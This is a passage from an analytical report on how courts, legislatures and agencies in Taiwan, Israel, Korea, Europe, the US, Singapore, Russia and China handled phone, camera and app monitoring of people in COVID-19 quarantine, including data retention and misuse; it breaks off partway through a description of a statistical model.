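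The Polish system also assumed that everyone had their own phone number. Families often registered one number for the whole household, so the ministry later added a function for correcting duplicates. Taiwan lent phones to people who had none. This spared them a declaration and put them under the same checks as everyone else, but it also stopped anyone from avoiding the electronic fence by not owning a phone.

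## How courts and legislatures judged proportionality

People under quarantine or lockdown orders could seldom refuse monitoring freely, so governments had to justify it on grounds other than consent, and courts and parliaments had to decide whether those grounds were good enough. Most used some form of *proportionality*, the test of whether a measure that limits a right is lawful, suited to its aim, necessary and not excessive. The test appears in the "Limitations Clause" of Israel's Basic Law on human dignity and liberty and in Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. South Korea's Constitutional Court calls it the principle against excessive restriction. American courts instead judge searches by whether they are reasonable.

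### The test applied to Taiwan's electronic fence

A court applies the steps of the proportionality test in order, and a measure that fails any one of them is unlawful. Taiwan's electronic fence is a good example because lawyers disagreed about whether it was legal even though it was milder than many systems.

Courts first consider the *legal basis*: a law has to authorise the measure clearly enough for people to foresee what the state may do to them. To track phones, Taiwan's government relied on general powers in two laws, neither of which mentioned phone tracking. The Communicable Disease Control Act let the authorities confine people who had been in contact with patients and take necessary measures. A special COVID-19 law of 25 February 2020 let the head of the pandemic command centre take whatever response measures were necessary to control the epidemic. Critics objected that nobody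 could foresee from the words "necessary measures" that the state would estimate their position every ten minutes.

The legislature could have authorised phone tracking in the special law. The phone-tracking fence had been running for almost three weeks when the law passed, and one more clause would have covered it. The same law spelled out other intrusions, allowing officials to film people who broke quarantine or seemed likely to, and to publish their personal data. Supporters of the government could answer that a legislature cannot list in advance the tools that an unknown disease will call for, which is a fair defence of the first weeks but a weaker one afterwards.

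Next, the measure must have a *legitimate aim*, which is rarely in dispute. Slowing an epidemic qualifies, as the Israeli petitioners, for example, conceded. This step would matter if a government used quarantine data to keep people away from a demonstration.

A measure passes the *suitability* test if it can contribute to the aim at all, even imperfectly. The fence's weak point was the accuracy of cell-site location. In a case decided by the Supreme Court of Korea (2023), a customer had sued the phone company KT for the locations of the base stations his phone had used for calls. The lower court found that these data described the stations and not the customer, because a phone may connect to a station some distance away. The Supreme Court dismissed the customer's appeal.

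By that reasoning, a single reading from one station would be a poor basis for a fine. Taiwan's fence used such readings only to decide whom to text, call or visit, and rough data can still help with that. Electronic Fence 2.0, which searched for listed phones near large events, was worse at identifying whom to contact because its search areas included places unrelated to the events.

A measure passes the *necessity* test if no less intrusive measure would have worked as well. Phone calls are less intrusive than the fence, but people can answer a mobile phone anywhere. Visits would show whether people were at home, but Taiwan had about 55,000 people in home quarantine in spring 2020, and officers could not have visited them all several times a day. A satellite-positioning app would have been more precise and so more intrusive. The fence therefore has a good case for passing this test, though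 the case depends on the number of people in quarantine. A country with a few hundred could visit or telephone them all.

The last step is *balance*, where judges weigh a measure's harms against its benefits. Even the gentlest measure that works can do more harm than good. The harms here are two weeks of location estimates for each person, night-time knocks at the door and the risk of misuse. The benefit is the infections prevented by the monitoring, not counting those prevented by the quarantine order itself. Judges usually have little evidence of that benefit, so many prefer to decide a case at an earlier step.

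### Israel's parliament ends the police checks

In March 2020 the Israeli government gave two bodies access to phone data through emergency regulations, which did not need a vote in parliament. The police could obtain samples of location data from phone companies to check whether the phones of people under quarantine orders were at the right addresses. The Israel Security Agency, also called the Shin Bet, could trace the contacts of infected people. Only the police were monitoring compliance, but the two powers were challenged in court together.

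The petitioners in the Israeli Supreme Court case *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) included the Association for Civil Rights in Israel and Adalah, a legal centre for the country's Arab minority. A new parliament had just taken office and had no committees to oversee the regulations. On 19 March the court ordered the security agency to stop its tracking at noon on 24 March unless the Knesset had formed the committees by then, and it limited the tracking to people who had tested positive. The Knesset formed the committees on the day of the deadline. The government also amended the police rules after remarks by the judges on 25 March, and the police figures on location checks begin the next day.

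By then the government had promised the court that it would put the police power into a statute. Its bill passed a first reading, but a committee followed the advice of the Knesset's legal adviser and refused to let it go through all three readings in one day. The Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee then held four long meetings and invited privacy and public health experts and civil society groups. The Times of Israel reported that the committee voted to freeze the bill on 22 April, hours before the police regulations expired.

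The judges described the end of the bill slightly differently, saying that the government asked not to proceed after hearing the committee's reservations. The government probably withdrew a bill it expected to lose. Either way, the police checks stopped and the petitions against them became moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the checks were proportionate.

Ayelet Shaked, a committee member whose party was in the caretaker government, made the best-known argument against the checks. She wrote on Twitter that police were already making thousands of home visits, so the harm to privacy outweighed the benefit. Other members may have had different reasons.

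Shaked's argument combines necessity and balance, and it is convincing for spot checks. A location sample and a visit both show where somebody is at one moment, and officers had to investigate in person anyway when a phone was in the wrong place. The phone data mainly saved time. Police located 7,228 people in 24 days. If a visit took half an hour, visiting them all would have taken about 150 hours a day, or 19 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a national police force could probably have managed.

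Visits could not have replaced a system like Taiwan's, which checked everyone around the clock, so the argument would be weaker there. Visits also expose officers to infection. The checks at issue did have some use, since they found the phones of about one person in eight away from the registered address.

### The security service and the need for a statute

*Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, decided on 26 April, concerned only the Shin Bet. When somebody tested positive, the health ministry gave the agency the patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. The agency worked out where the patient had been in the previous 14 days and who had been close by for more than 15 minutes. It sent those people's details to the ministry, which told them by text to quarantine at home for 14 days.

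This was contact tracing, but it bears on enforcement for two reasons. It determined who came under a quarantine order and therefore whom the police could check. The judges also had to decide whether a government can order phone monitoring under a vague general power, a question that arises with any kind of phone monitoring.

#### The government's case

The government admitted that the tracking intruded on privacy but argued that it saved lives. Investigators had at first interviewed each patient and published the patient's movements. As cases rose, interviews took too long, and the ministry believed every hour counted because contacts who didn't know they had been exposed would keep meeting people. The ministry judged private companies' technology inadequate, and large international firms did not respond favourably to its requests for help. Officials also considered giving the task to the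 police, but experts found the Shin Bet's abilities clearly superior.

The Israeli government weighed the right to life and the economy against the right to privacy. By late April Israel had more than 15,000 confirmed cases, about 200 deaths and more than a million unemployed people. Esther Hayut, the court's president, accepted that finding contacts quickly made a real contribution to saving lives. The judgment gives no estimate of how many, and Deputy President Hanan Melcer noted that some contacts the agency found were not tested because test kits were scarce. Any benefit from the tracking came mostly from getting exposed people to stay at home.

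Justice Noam Sohlberg found this argument strongest. He wrote that the extra loss of privacy was tolerable in an age when companies share location data freely. He also thought that human dignity includes protecting other people, so a person who accepted the tracking for their neighbours' sake was exercising that dignity. This reasoning applies well to volunteers, but poorly to a system that tracked people whether or not they agreed.

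#### Why a general power was not enough

The Shin Bet law allows the government, with a Knesset committee's consent, to give the agency tasks outside its usual work to protect "essential national security interests". The petitioners said that an epidemic was not a security matter. Hayut examined the clause's drafting history. The first draft had referred only to essential interests of the state, and some Knesset members had feared that a government could use it for economic or social purposes, so they had narrowed it to national security. A deputy attorney general had explained at the time that the clause might cover an enemy flooding the country with counterfeit money.

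Hayut used this to derive a test of "severe, imminent danger" to the country's people or its system of government. The danger has to be much graver than ordinary threats to public order, and so close that there is no time to develop a better alternative. COVID-19 met the test in March 2020, so the government had acted lawfully at the start.

But the justification weakened with time. Under Israeli case law, the legislature must set basic policy on matters that seriously limit rights, unless it has expressly delegated the decision. The court had earlier applied this rule when a defence minister used a vaguely worded power to exempt religious students from military service. Hayut reasoned that urgency can excuse a vague authorisation for a few weeks, but not once the Knesset has had time to debate. The court held unanimously that the tracking could not continue under the general clause after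 30 April unless the government started passing a temporary statute, in which case the existing arrangement could run for a few more weeks.

Hayut used the police bill to show the value of legislation. Members of the Knesset had questioned experts in public, and the power had lapsed. Ministers acting alone, or a small committee that normally met in secret, might never have raised the same doubts. The requirement of a statute therefore applies at least as strongly to compliance checks, which are less urgent than contact tracing. Health officials need to find an unknown contact within hours, but they already know the name and address of someone in quarantine.

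The court decided the case on the legal basis, so Hayut did not have to rule on whether the tracking was proportionate and only made observations. She thought the intrusion especially severe because a security service was using tools designed for enemies to track people who meant the state no harm, and because the system was compulsory and partly secret. She urged the government to look for a transparent, voluntary alternative and mentioned HaMagen, the health ministry's app. Melcer did apply the proportionality test and found the tracking proportionate until 30 April. He reasoned that the state may act against a grave and uncertain danger before it has proof, but only while parliament oversees the action and no gentler means is available.

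Melcer also wanted any future law to bar the use of the tracking data in criminal investigations and as evidence in trials. Breaking a quarantine order was an offence, so without this safeguard, the movements the agency had reconstructed to warn a patient's contacts could also be evidence that the patient had gone out illegally.

According to Sohlberg's opinion, staff opened a file only as part of a random sample or when someone who had received a text disputed it, which left recipients outside the sample to spot errors themselves. The judges divided over journalists, whose sources the tracking might expose. Hayut and Melcer ruled that a journalist who tested positive could refuse tracking and would then have 24 hours to ask a court to keep their details from the agency. Meanwhile, investigators would interview the journalist in person, and the journalist would undertake to warn their sources.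 Sohlberg dissented because the delay would leave exposed people uninformed.

#### The 2021 judgment

In July 2020 the Knesset passed a temporary statute that fixed the defect the court had identified. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel then challenged the statute's use. On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court ruled by a majority that the state could no longer routinely track patients. From mid-March the Shin Bet could trace the contacts only of patients who did not cooperate with human investigators.

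This time the outcome depended on necessity. By 2021 Israel had many more investigators, so interviewing patients was a realistic and less intrusive option, except when a patient refused to talk.

Quarantine enforcement can also be limited to people whose own behaviour gives a reason for monitoring. South Korea reserved its wristband for people who had already broken the rules, and judges in Louisville ordered ankle monitors after seeing evidence about the particular person's behaviour. Such a rule spares most people, but a state that monitors only known violators will miss those whom nobody has reported. It also needs a fair way to decide who counts as uncooperative, since a patient may be willing to help but unable to remember two weeks of movements.

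### Slovakia's telecom law and France's drones

Other European courts also focused on the laws that authorized the monitoring. In March 2020 Slovakia's parliament changed the telecommunications act to let the public health authority obtain phone companies' data to fight the epidemic. Opposition members challenged the change, and on 13 May the Constitutional Court suspended parts of it because it found the wording too vague and the protection against misuse too weak.

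Slovakia's parliament had passed a law of the kind the Israeli court was asking for, but it still failed in court. A statute protects people only if it clearly states who may see their data, for what purpose and for how long. The decision was a provisional suspension, so it did not settle whether a better-written law could have allowed the same access.

In Paris, the police flew drones to look for gatherings that broke the COVID-19 rules. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'homme asked the courts to stop the flights. A lower court refused, but on 18 May 2020 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ordered the police to stop immediately.

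The police had argued that their drones did not process personal data. The aircraft flew at 80 to 100 metres with a wide-angle lens, carried no memory card and showed officers only whether a crowd had formed. The judge accepted that this was a legitimate use. But the drones had a zoom and could fly lower, and nothing in the equipment prevented an officer from identifying someone. The images were therefore personal data, and the police could not collect them without a formal regulation adopted after an opinion from the data protection authority. Otherwise, they had to fit the drones with a device that made identification impossible.

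The French judge considered what the police drones could do rather than what the police said they did with them. For the TELUS mobility data, Canada's privacy commissioner gave weight to the contracts and access rules that kept the few officials with access from identifying anyone. The French approach protects people better against a police force, which can quickly change its flying instructions and has reasons to identify people. The Canadian approach is workable where the company keeps the raw data and gives officials only totals.

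The Paris police then tried software that blurred people before the images reached officers in the control room. In December 2020 the Council of State ruled that the blurring was not enough, because the drones still collected identifiable images first. Parliament passed a law on police drones in January 2022.

### Korean judges and the visitors to Itaewon

In May 2020 an outbreak among people who had visited nightclubs in Itaewon, a district of Seoul, grew to 277 cases. Health officials asked phone companies for the details of people whose phones had connected to base stations near the clubs, and texted those people to recommend a test. *South Korea*, an entry in a list of pandemic rulings compiled by ELTE, a university in Budapest, adds that the search covered people who had been in the area for more than 30 minutes. One of them filed a constitutional complaint, arguing that the officials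 had treated everyone in a busy district as a suspected case.

The officials had deleted the data before the complaint arrived on 29 July 2020. A court could have dismissed the case because there was nothing left to put right. The Constitutional Court decided it anyway on 25 April 2024, because the same thing could happen again and the question was important. This was sensible, since the law required officials to delete the data after using them, and almost nobody could have obtained a ruling otherwise.

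The judges rejected the complaint, although ELTE's entry describes the information the government had collected as "constitutionally sensitive". They applied the full proportionality test. Preventing the spread of disease was a legitimate aim, and contacting people who might have caught the virus was a suitable way to pursue it. The judges thought that officials had limited the intrusion sufficiently, and that protecting life and health outweighed the individual's control over personal information.

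The reasoning on suitability is hard to reconcile with the KT judgment of the previous year. If connecting to a base station shows little about where a caller was, many of the people in the Itaewon search had presumably been in a restaurant or a flat nearby and had never entered a club. The two rulings are compatible only because an unnecessary text recommending a test does limited harm. Ordering everyone in the search to quarantine on the same evidence would have been much harder to defend.

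Safeguards written into the law probably helped the government. In July 2022 the Constitutional Court of Korea had held that a law letting investigators obtain phone subscribers' details passed the proportionality test but violated due process, because nobody had to tell the subscribers afterwards. One judge would also have found the law disproportionate, because it handed over resident registration numbers, which can give access to other sensitive records, and had no rules on storage or deletion. The infectious disease law used in Itaewon required officials to notify people and delete their data.

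Other Korean complaints about pandemic rules failed on procedure. The court dismissed a church's challenge to the provisions that allowed limits on worship because the provisions affected nobody until officials issued an order under them. A person who wanted to hold a rally challenged one such order, and the court dismissed that case because the complainant should have gone to an administrative court. An administrative court can strike down an order, but the order may have lapsed by the time the court hears the case.

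Delay weakens every ruling of this kind. The Itaewon decision came almost four years after the search, and the Korean court's cases took an average of 809 days in 2023. Israel's judges acted within days because they could issue interim orders while still considering the case. An interim order is the only ruling that can help someone during a two-week quarantine.

### What European law allows now

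The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, would have prohibited much of Moscow's camera system had it applied there. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face identification in public places, except to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a threat of a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry at least four years in prison. National law must also permit each use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it beforehand.

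Breaking quarantine is not on the list of crimes. A government might argue that an infected person in a crowd is an imminent threat to life, but the exception requires a specific threat, and most people in quarantine turn out not to be infected. A search for thousands of them would therefore be hard to justify under the exception, though a search for one confirmed patient with a very dangerous disease would be easier to defend.

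The ban applies to law enforcement, so a health ministry that ran its own cameras to check compliance might fall outside it, although the GDPR would still require a specific law for processing people's faces. The ban also covers only live searches. Police may search recorded footage later under looser conditions, which include a link to a crime or a missing person. The ban does not cover face verification, and the Act does not list it as high-risk if its only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. An app like Poland's could therefore ask for selfies again if a proportionate law supported it.

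The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 allows the use of phone companies' location data only if the data is anonymous, the user consents or a special law permits it. Such a law must be necessary and proportionate, and must serve a listed purpose such as public security. Public health is not listed, so a government would have to argue that an epidemic threatens public security.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these exceptions strictly. In October 2020, in another case brought by La Quadrature du Net, it held that a state may make companies keep everyone's location data only for a limited time and only when it faces a serious threat to national security. It allowed real-time collection of a person's location only where there was a valid reason to suspect a link to terrorism, with prior approval by a court or independent body. The case did not concern an epidemic, but a European copy of Taiwan's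 fence would track tens of thousands of people in real time without any suspicion against them. A government would therefore need persuasive reasons for giving a quarantine order the same weight as a terrorism inquiry.

### The American ruling on geofence warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. For a long time it was unclear whether the government was conducting a search when it obtained a few hours of someone's location data from a company. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it was in *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026).

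The case began with the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a *geofence warrant*, which ordered Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the crime. Google first supplied records without names, covering the period from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. The police picked out some phones, received two hours of movements for those, and then learned the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged.

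The data came from Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes to within about 20 metres. In 2018 the court had already protected a week of cell-site location data, which placed a suspect within an area of 0.3 to 10 square kilometres about 100 times a day. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five judges, reasoned that more precise and frequent data deserved at least as much protection. A sixth judge, Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result, and three dissented.

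The government mainly argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Its lawyers wrote that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. Kagan answered that a single visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic can be exactly what someone wants to keep private. Police also choose the two hours in hindsight from a complete record, so a short extract does not reduce their power to look. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the period too brief and stressed that the boundary surrounded a public place.

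In her reply to him, Kagan recalled a 1984 case in which the court treated the use of even a simple radio beeper as a search because it could reveal whether a person was in a home at a particular time. A quarantine check is meant to reveal the same thing. After *Chatrie*, a health department that demanded a phone's location from a company to see whether its owner was at home would almost certainly be carrying out a search, even if it took only one reading.

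That does not make the check illegal, because the Constitution forbids only unreasonable searches. The judges left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was specific enough and rested on probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the ruling important but narrow because it did not settle whether any warrant could properly authorise a geofence search.

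Quarantine checks might also fall under different rules from those Kagan discussed in *Chatrie*, because her remarks on warrants concerned searches for evidence of a crime. American courts have sometimes applied looser rules when officials have another purpose, such as public safety. In 1967 the Supreme Court required warrants for housing inspections but let judges issue them for a whole area, without evidence of a violation in any particular home. A health department could seek a similar warrant covering everyone on its quarantine list. Its case would be weaker if it passed each alert to prosecutors.

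Google says it can no longer respond to geofence warrants for Location History, which it began storing on users' own phones in July 2025. Phone companies still hold cell-site records, and other apps still collect location data. The court did not rule on data that the government buys, such as the data the CDC bought from SafeGraph.

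## How long the data are kept and who else uses them

The duty to delete phone records probably helped the Korean government defend the Itaewon search. Deletion matters just as much for quarantine checks, because a thief, a detective or a city official can use the records long after a person's week or two of checks has ended.

### What a system needs to keep

If a system records Ruta's position every ten minutes and asks for three selfies a day, after 14 days her government has 2,016 positions and 42 photos, most of them from inside her sister's flat. Checking that she stayed there requires far less data. Her phone could compare each position with the address and send the server only "home" or "away", and the server could immediately discard every "home". By the end of her quarantine, the server would hold a single entry, for the evening when her phone placed her across the street.

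A thief who stole that entry would learn almost nothing about her. But if the ministry fined her for that evening, the word "away" would be the only evidence. The full location data might support her story by showing the phone's recorded position jumping across the street and back while its margin of error grew. A sensible rule would be to keep the readings from around the time of an alert until the time for an appeal runs out, and to delete everything else.

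Singapore's tracing app kept its log on users' phones, which deleted entries after 25 days, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021), a parliamentary reply published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. When someone left the programme, staff deleted that person's registration from the server within five working days. After that, nobody could decrypt the traces that the person's phone had left on other phones. Records that users had already uploaded for contact tracing stayed on the server.

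The storage period determines how many people a single leak can expose. If 1,000 people a day enter a 14-day quarantine, a system that deletes each record when the quarantine ends holds data on 14,000 people. A system that deletes each record 28 days after that holds data on 42,000. After two years, a system that keeps records for six years holds data on 730,000 people, nearly all of whom have finished quarantine.

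### Promises in Poland and Israel

When Poland launched its selfie app, the digital affairs minister, Marek Zagórski, promised that users' data would not be "collected or stored unnecessarily", Notes from Poland reported. The app's first terms of use, though, allowed the ministry to keep data for six years. A government may need records of alerts and fines for years in case someone contests a fine in court, but this does not justify keeping the records of people who answered every request.

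Stricter terms later limited the storage of photos and other data to the time a user spent in quarantine, AlgorithmWatch reported in late 2021. But its reporter, who had quarantined that April, reinstalled the app a few months later and could still log in, though the app showed the wrong end date for the quarantine. So at least an account linked to a phone number had survived, but this does not prove that the selfies had. The reporter repeatedly asked the ministry's data protection officer, under the GDPR's right of access, what data the ministry still held, and received no answer.

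The Israeli police described a more selective approach. Bob reported that their technology director told the Knesset they had erased the addresses and personal details of the 6,308 people whose phones were in the right place, while officers followed up the other 920. This is close to the sensible rule for Ruta's records, because only people with an open case stay on file. The evidence for the erasure is the police's own statement. Some critics feared that the police could use the quarantine power to get addresses for other investigations without the warrant normally required. The police answered that they used the addresses only to enforce the coronavirus rules.

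### Taiwan's 28 days

On 28 January 2020, before Taiwan's electronic fence existed, a cabinet meeting decided that the system would stop when the epidemic ended and that agencies would then destroy its data. In May the Central Epidemic Command Center set a 28-day limit, twice the longest incubation period, on how long shops and other venues could keep customer lists, according to its *CECC announces guidelines for contact-information-based measures for COVID-19*. In January 2021 the center's head showed reporters a chart with the same limit for all the data collected.

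When the Control Yuan asked whether anyone enforced the 28-day limit, the agencies contradicted each other. The telecommunications regulator, which had arranged the contract for the fence, said it had received no clear instruction on how long to keep the data. The command centre's deputy head replied that officials had stated the limit at several meetings. The cabinet's cyber security department had deletion logs for the central platform but could not produce any from the five phone companies. Another rule, which may have covered the alert texts, required those companies to keep communication records for at least a year.

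Deleting the fence's records also left the underlying data in place. Jyan Hong-wei, the head of cyber security, told the Control Yuan that the positions came from the companies' ordinary customer records, which the deletion did not cover. A phone company could therefore comply with the 28-day limit and still hold records of where a customer had been. Electronic Fence 3.0 relied on records of this kind in 2022.

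Individuals had little chance of finding out more. One person asked to see and delete the data that the fence had collected, and filed several administrative appeals and lawsuits, all of which failed. In a 2020 ruling, the Taipei High Administrative Court noted that the disease control agency did not hold the data because the regulator had arranged their collection. The regulator told the Control Yuan that it did not hold them either. Eigen and Wang pointed out that the entry form had no information about storage or deletion, so travellers could not have learned this in advance.

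Two months after the Control Yuan's report, the command centre issued audit guidelines, *防疫個人資料稽核指引* (2022). These applied the 28-day guidelines only to check-in data and left other pandemic data to general privacy law, which requires deletion once the purpose has ended. The command centre closed on 1 May 2023, according to Taiwan CDC's *2023年5月1日起防疫降階* (2023). The government does not appear to have published confirmation that the fence data were deleted. The central platform's records probably were, since its automatic deletion left logs. It is less certain that the phone companies deleted their copies, because nobody outside the companies seems to have checked.

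Taiwan's check-in data show why outside audits matter. From May 2021, people entering shops and other venues scanned a code and sent a free text message so that officials could trace contacts. Auditors found in May 2022 that the regulator had not checked all the places where the messages were stored, including backup servers, the Taipei Times reported. Some health agencies had opened the messages on private computers and phones, where staff could still download them after the scheme ended. The auditors followed up, and by the end of 2022 the agencies had closed the databases and destroyed the downloaded copies. The messages totaled about 4.78 billion. The fence data never had an equivalent public audit.

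Contact-tracing records were kept longer. In October 2023 the disease control agency's *接觸者健康追蹤管理系統資料封存及刪除作業* (2023) allowed staff to use lists of patients' contacts for 180 days after health monitoring ended. The system then blocks access to the lists and later deletes them.

### Leaks in Moscow

Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said on 4 June 2020 that the city would destroy all the data in the Social Monitoring app and the digital pass system. According to Luxmoore's *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain*, some data could still be used "in exceptional circumstances", which Sobyanin apparently did not define. It is unclear whether the city kept its promise.

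Some people's data had been exposed before the promise was made. On 18 May the newspaper Kommersant reported that anyone could search an online database of fines and find the names and passport details of thousands of Russians fined for breaking self-isolation. These data leaked from enforcement, the final step of the process, so destroying every selfie and position in the app would not have removed them. Patients who had been wrongly fined were exposed in the same way as people who had gone out.

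The face recognition data sold in Moscow came from the city's general camera network, which police also used to catch people breaking quarantine. Nothing suggests that the sellers used the quarantine list itself. Anna Kuznetsova of Roskomsvoboda, who had obtained a month of data on her own movements, sued the city's Information Technology Department in September 2020. Roskomsvoboda had documented at least seven Moscow residents whose data were for sale that year, Human Rights Watch reported. It also found that officers received the camera data through web links, which they could easily pass on. Luxmoore described a database that thousands of officers could open at any time, so a single dishonest officer could leak the data.

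As of October 2020, investigators had opened a criminal case against two law enforcement officials over the alleged sale, but the outcome is unclear. A Moscow district court had already weakened the legal protection in a case about a protester's arrest. It accepted the department's argument that its face recognition data were not personal data because the department did not know the names of the people on police lists. The sale of a named person's movements is strong evidence against that argument.

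### Tracing and check-in data in criminal cases

In Singapore, police obtained data from TraceTogether, the contact-tracing app, while investigating a murder committed in May 2020. The minister Vivian Balakrishnan defended this in parliament in January 2021, saying that police would use the data only for serious crimes and delete anything of no use, according to The Star's *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving murder* (2021). No official was punished. In response, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited use of the data to contact tracing and the investigation of listed serious offences.

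The law gave the public a clear limit, but it also confirmed that police could use data collected for health purposes. By April 2022, they had requested TraceTogether data only for the murder case, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022).

A similar problem came to light in Taiwan when a judge wrote publicly that criminal investigators applying for search warrants were using suspects' check-in texts to work out their movements (王琮儀, 2022, *國家可以窺探人民隱私嗎？*). The command centre had said that only disease control staff would use the messages. In September 2021 the justice ministry advised that phone companies could withhold them from investigators without breaking the surveillance law. The regulator then promised to have the companies remove the messages from the records they gave to police. No penalty for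 the investigators is known.

Health officials also used phone data for new purposes. In May 2021, during an outbreak in Taipei's Wanhua district, they asked phone companies to identify people whose phones had connected to base stations in high-risk areas at certain times and frequencies. They then placed a warning on the health insurance records of more than 154,000 people, which doctors saw when the patient handed over the card. This use was closer to tracing than to enforcement, but some clinics turned the patients away. Officials announced the measure on 28 May, one day before it ended, and the Control Yuan criticised them for not warning people first. Someone who had only changed trains in the district several times could have been refused treatment without knowing why.

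### Red codes for bank depositors

Officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of China's Henan province, misused the health code system. Four rural banks in the province had frozen deposits, and in June 2022 customers travelled to the city to protest. Several arrived with green codes that turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station, according to *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022). Red codes were meant for infected people and their close contacts, and barred holders from moving around freely.

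The city's disciplinary body found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 of them when scanning a code in a particular place. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reported that two senior members of the city's epidemic command had made the decision. They were Feng Xianbin, deputy secretary of the city's political and legal affairs committee, and Zhang Linlin, who led the local Communist Youth League. Three others carried out the decision. Health data do not show who has an account at a rural bank, so somebody must have matched a list of depositors with the code system.

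All five were disciplined, and Feng's punishment included a loss of party standing, according to Asia Financial. The news reports mention no criminal charges. Two days after the announcement, a National Health Commission official said that health codes should be used only for epidemic control (Zhang, 2022, *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*).

About two weeks later, some depositors reported red codes again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that many said their codes turned green as soon as they called a city hotline. A code that reflected a real exposure should not have changed after one phone call, although the red codes could have been innocent errors that the hotline corrected.

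Deleting location histories would not have prevented the Henan abuse, because the officials needed only the power to change a person's code. A safeguard would have to record who changes a code and why, and require a medical reason such as a positive test.

The Henan case came to light quickly because more than a thousand people saw their own codes change and could compare what had happened to them. When a police officer looks up someone's records, that person sees no sign of it. The public learned of the other cases through a minister's statement, a judge's article and an activist who obtained her own file. There were therefore probably more cases than those documented.

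### Whether the systems ended with the emergency

Sarkis Darbinyan of Roskomsvoboda warned in June 2020 that Russia's pandemic tools were a "first step to something much bigger". There is good historical reason to fear that emergency surveillance will outlast the emergency, but what happened to the pandemic systems depended on what they were built for.

Several tools built only for the pandemic did close. Israel's police checks ended after about a month, and South Korea stopped GPS monitoring in February 2022. Singapore went furthest by closing TraceTogether and SafeEntry, its check-in system, dismantling their servers and deleting the data by 1 February 2024, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), a notice from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The exception was the data from the murder case, which police will keep indefinitely in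 case someone challenges the conviction or sentence years later. This is a fair reason, since deleting the evidence could harm a wrongly convicted person.

Mothership (2023) reported that by February 2023 the health ministry had deleted "all identifiable" data from both systems. But the government had kept registration details so that it could restart the systems quickly if a dangerous variant appeared, and it deleted these only a year later. Registration had included an identity or phone number, so the earlier announcement was probably too broad. This strengthens the case for an independent audit that Chng (2024) made in *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency*.

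These systems needed staff to answer alerts and had little use once the disease no longer required quarantine, whereas police can use street cameras for almost anything. Moscow had cameras with face recognition before the pandemic, but quarantine gave the authorities a popular reason to use them. In autumn 2020 the city planned to add them to trams and a quarter of its underground trains. Four days after Sobyanin promised to destroy the app's data, President Vladimir Putin signed a law creating a single federal register of data on Russian citizens, which would include images from face recognition cameras.

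Taiwan kept its electronic fence running because officials found a new use for it. From 27 June 2021 arriving travellers had to quarantine in hotels or government facilities, so there was much less need to check private homes. Officials kept the fence because hotel staff had no power to stop a guest from leaving. By February 2022 three-quarters of the population had received two vaccine doses, and the Control Yuan concluded that the urgency of early 2020 could no longer justify tracking people under a vague general power. One of the scholars it consulted observed that nobody knew what would count as the end of the epidemic, so a promise to delete data "after the pandemic" let the government that held the data decide when to delete them.

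The way a law ends a monitoring system affects how soon the monitoring stops and the data are deleted. Israel's police regulations expired unless parliament acted, so doubts in one committee were enough to stop the checks. Singapore's law did not require the government to delete the data until a minister declared the systems unnecessary. The minister declared them unnecessary from 5 January 2024, almost eleven months after the public was told it could uninstall the app.

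Canada did not bring back the apps for its 2026 Ebola quarantine, but what travellers tell officials by telephone could still be used for other purposes, because officials may pass it on.

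## Whether monitoring changes behaviour

Governments can justify collecting location data more easily if monitoring keeps people at home who would otherwise go out. The number of people caught breaking the rules is not enough to measure this effect, because monitoring may deter people from leaving, which lowers the count, and it also helps officials notice those who leave anyway, which raises it.

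Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in quarantine go out each day, and officials who rely on phone calls detect 5 of them. The government then introduces an app, after which only 50 people a day go out, and the app detects 20 of them. Recorded breaches have quadrupled although actual breaches have halved. Recorded breaches can also fall while just as many people go out, if people learn to leave their phones at home.

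Comparing people with and without monitoring would avoid this problem if officials measured both groups in the same way, but no country left a comparable group unmonitored. South Korea came closest in March 2020, when its quarantine app was still optional and fewer than half of quarantined people had installed it. Jo reported that the share varied by region and reached 95.2 per cent in Ulsan. But people without the app still received phone calls, and they included older people who did not use smartphones, so the two groups differed in more than the app.

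Officials recorded three or four departures a day among the 4,787 app users, or about six to eight per 10,000, and published no figure for the other 5,807 people. Over the next eleven weeks, the typical rate for everyone in quarantine was 1.6 per 10,000. The earlier rate was probably higher because the app caught short trips that phone calls missed, or because the later count left out people who went home when an official asked them to. It is unlikely that app users were four times as disobedient as everyone else.

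### South Korea's heavier fines

The rate of 1.6 per 10,000 comes from Ryu and colleagues, who used the interior ministry's daily figures from 22 March to 10 June 2020. A median of 36,561 people were in quarantine each day, most of them travellers from abroad. Officials recorded a median of 6 breaches a day and never more than 13. On 5 April the government raised the maximum fine from 3 million to 10 million won and adopted a "one-strike-out" policy for people who broke quarantine.

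To see whether this made a difference, the researchers used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events:

log(expected breaches on day t) = β₀ + β₁xₜ

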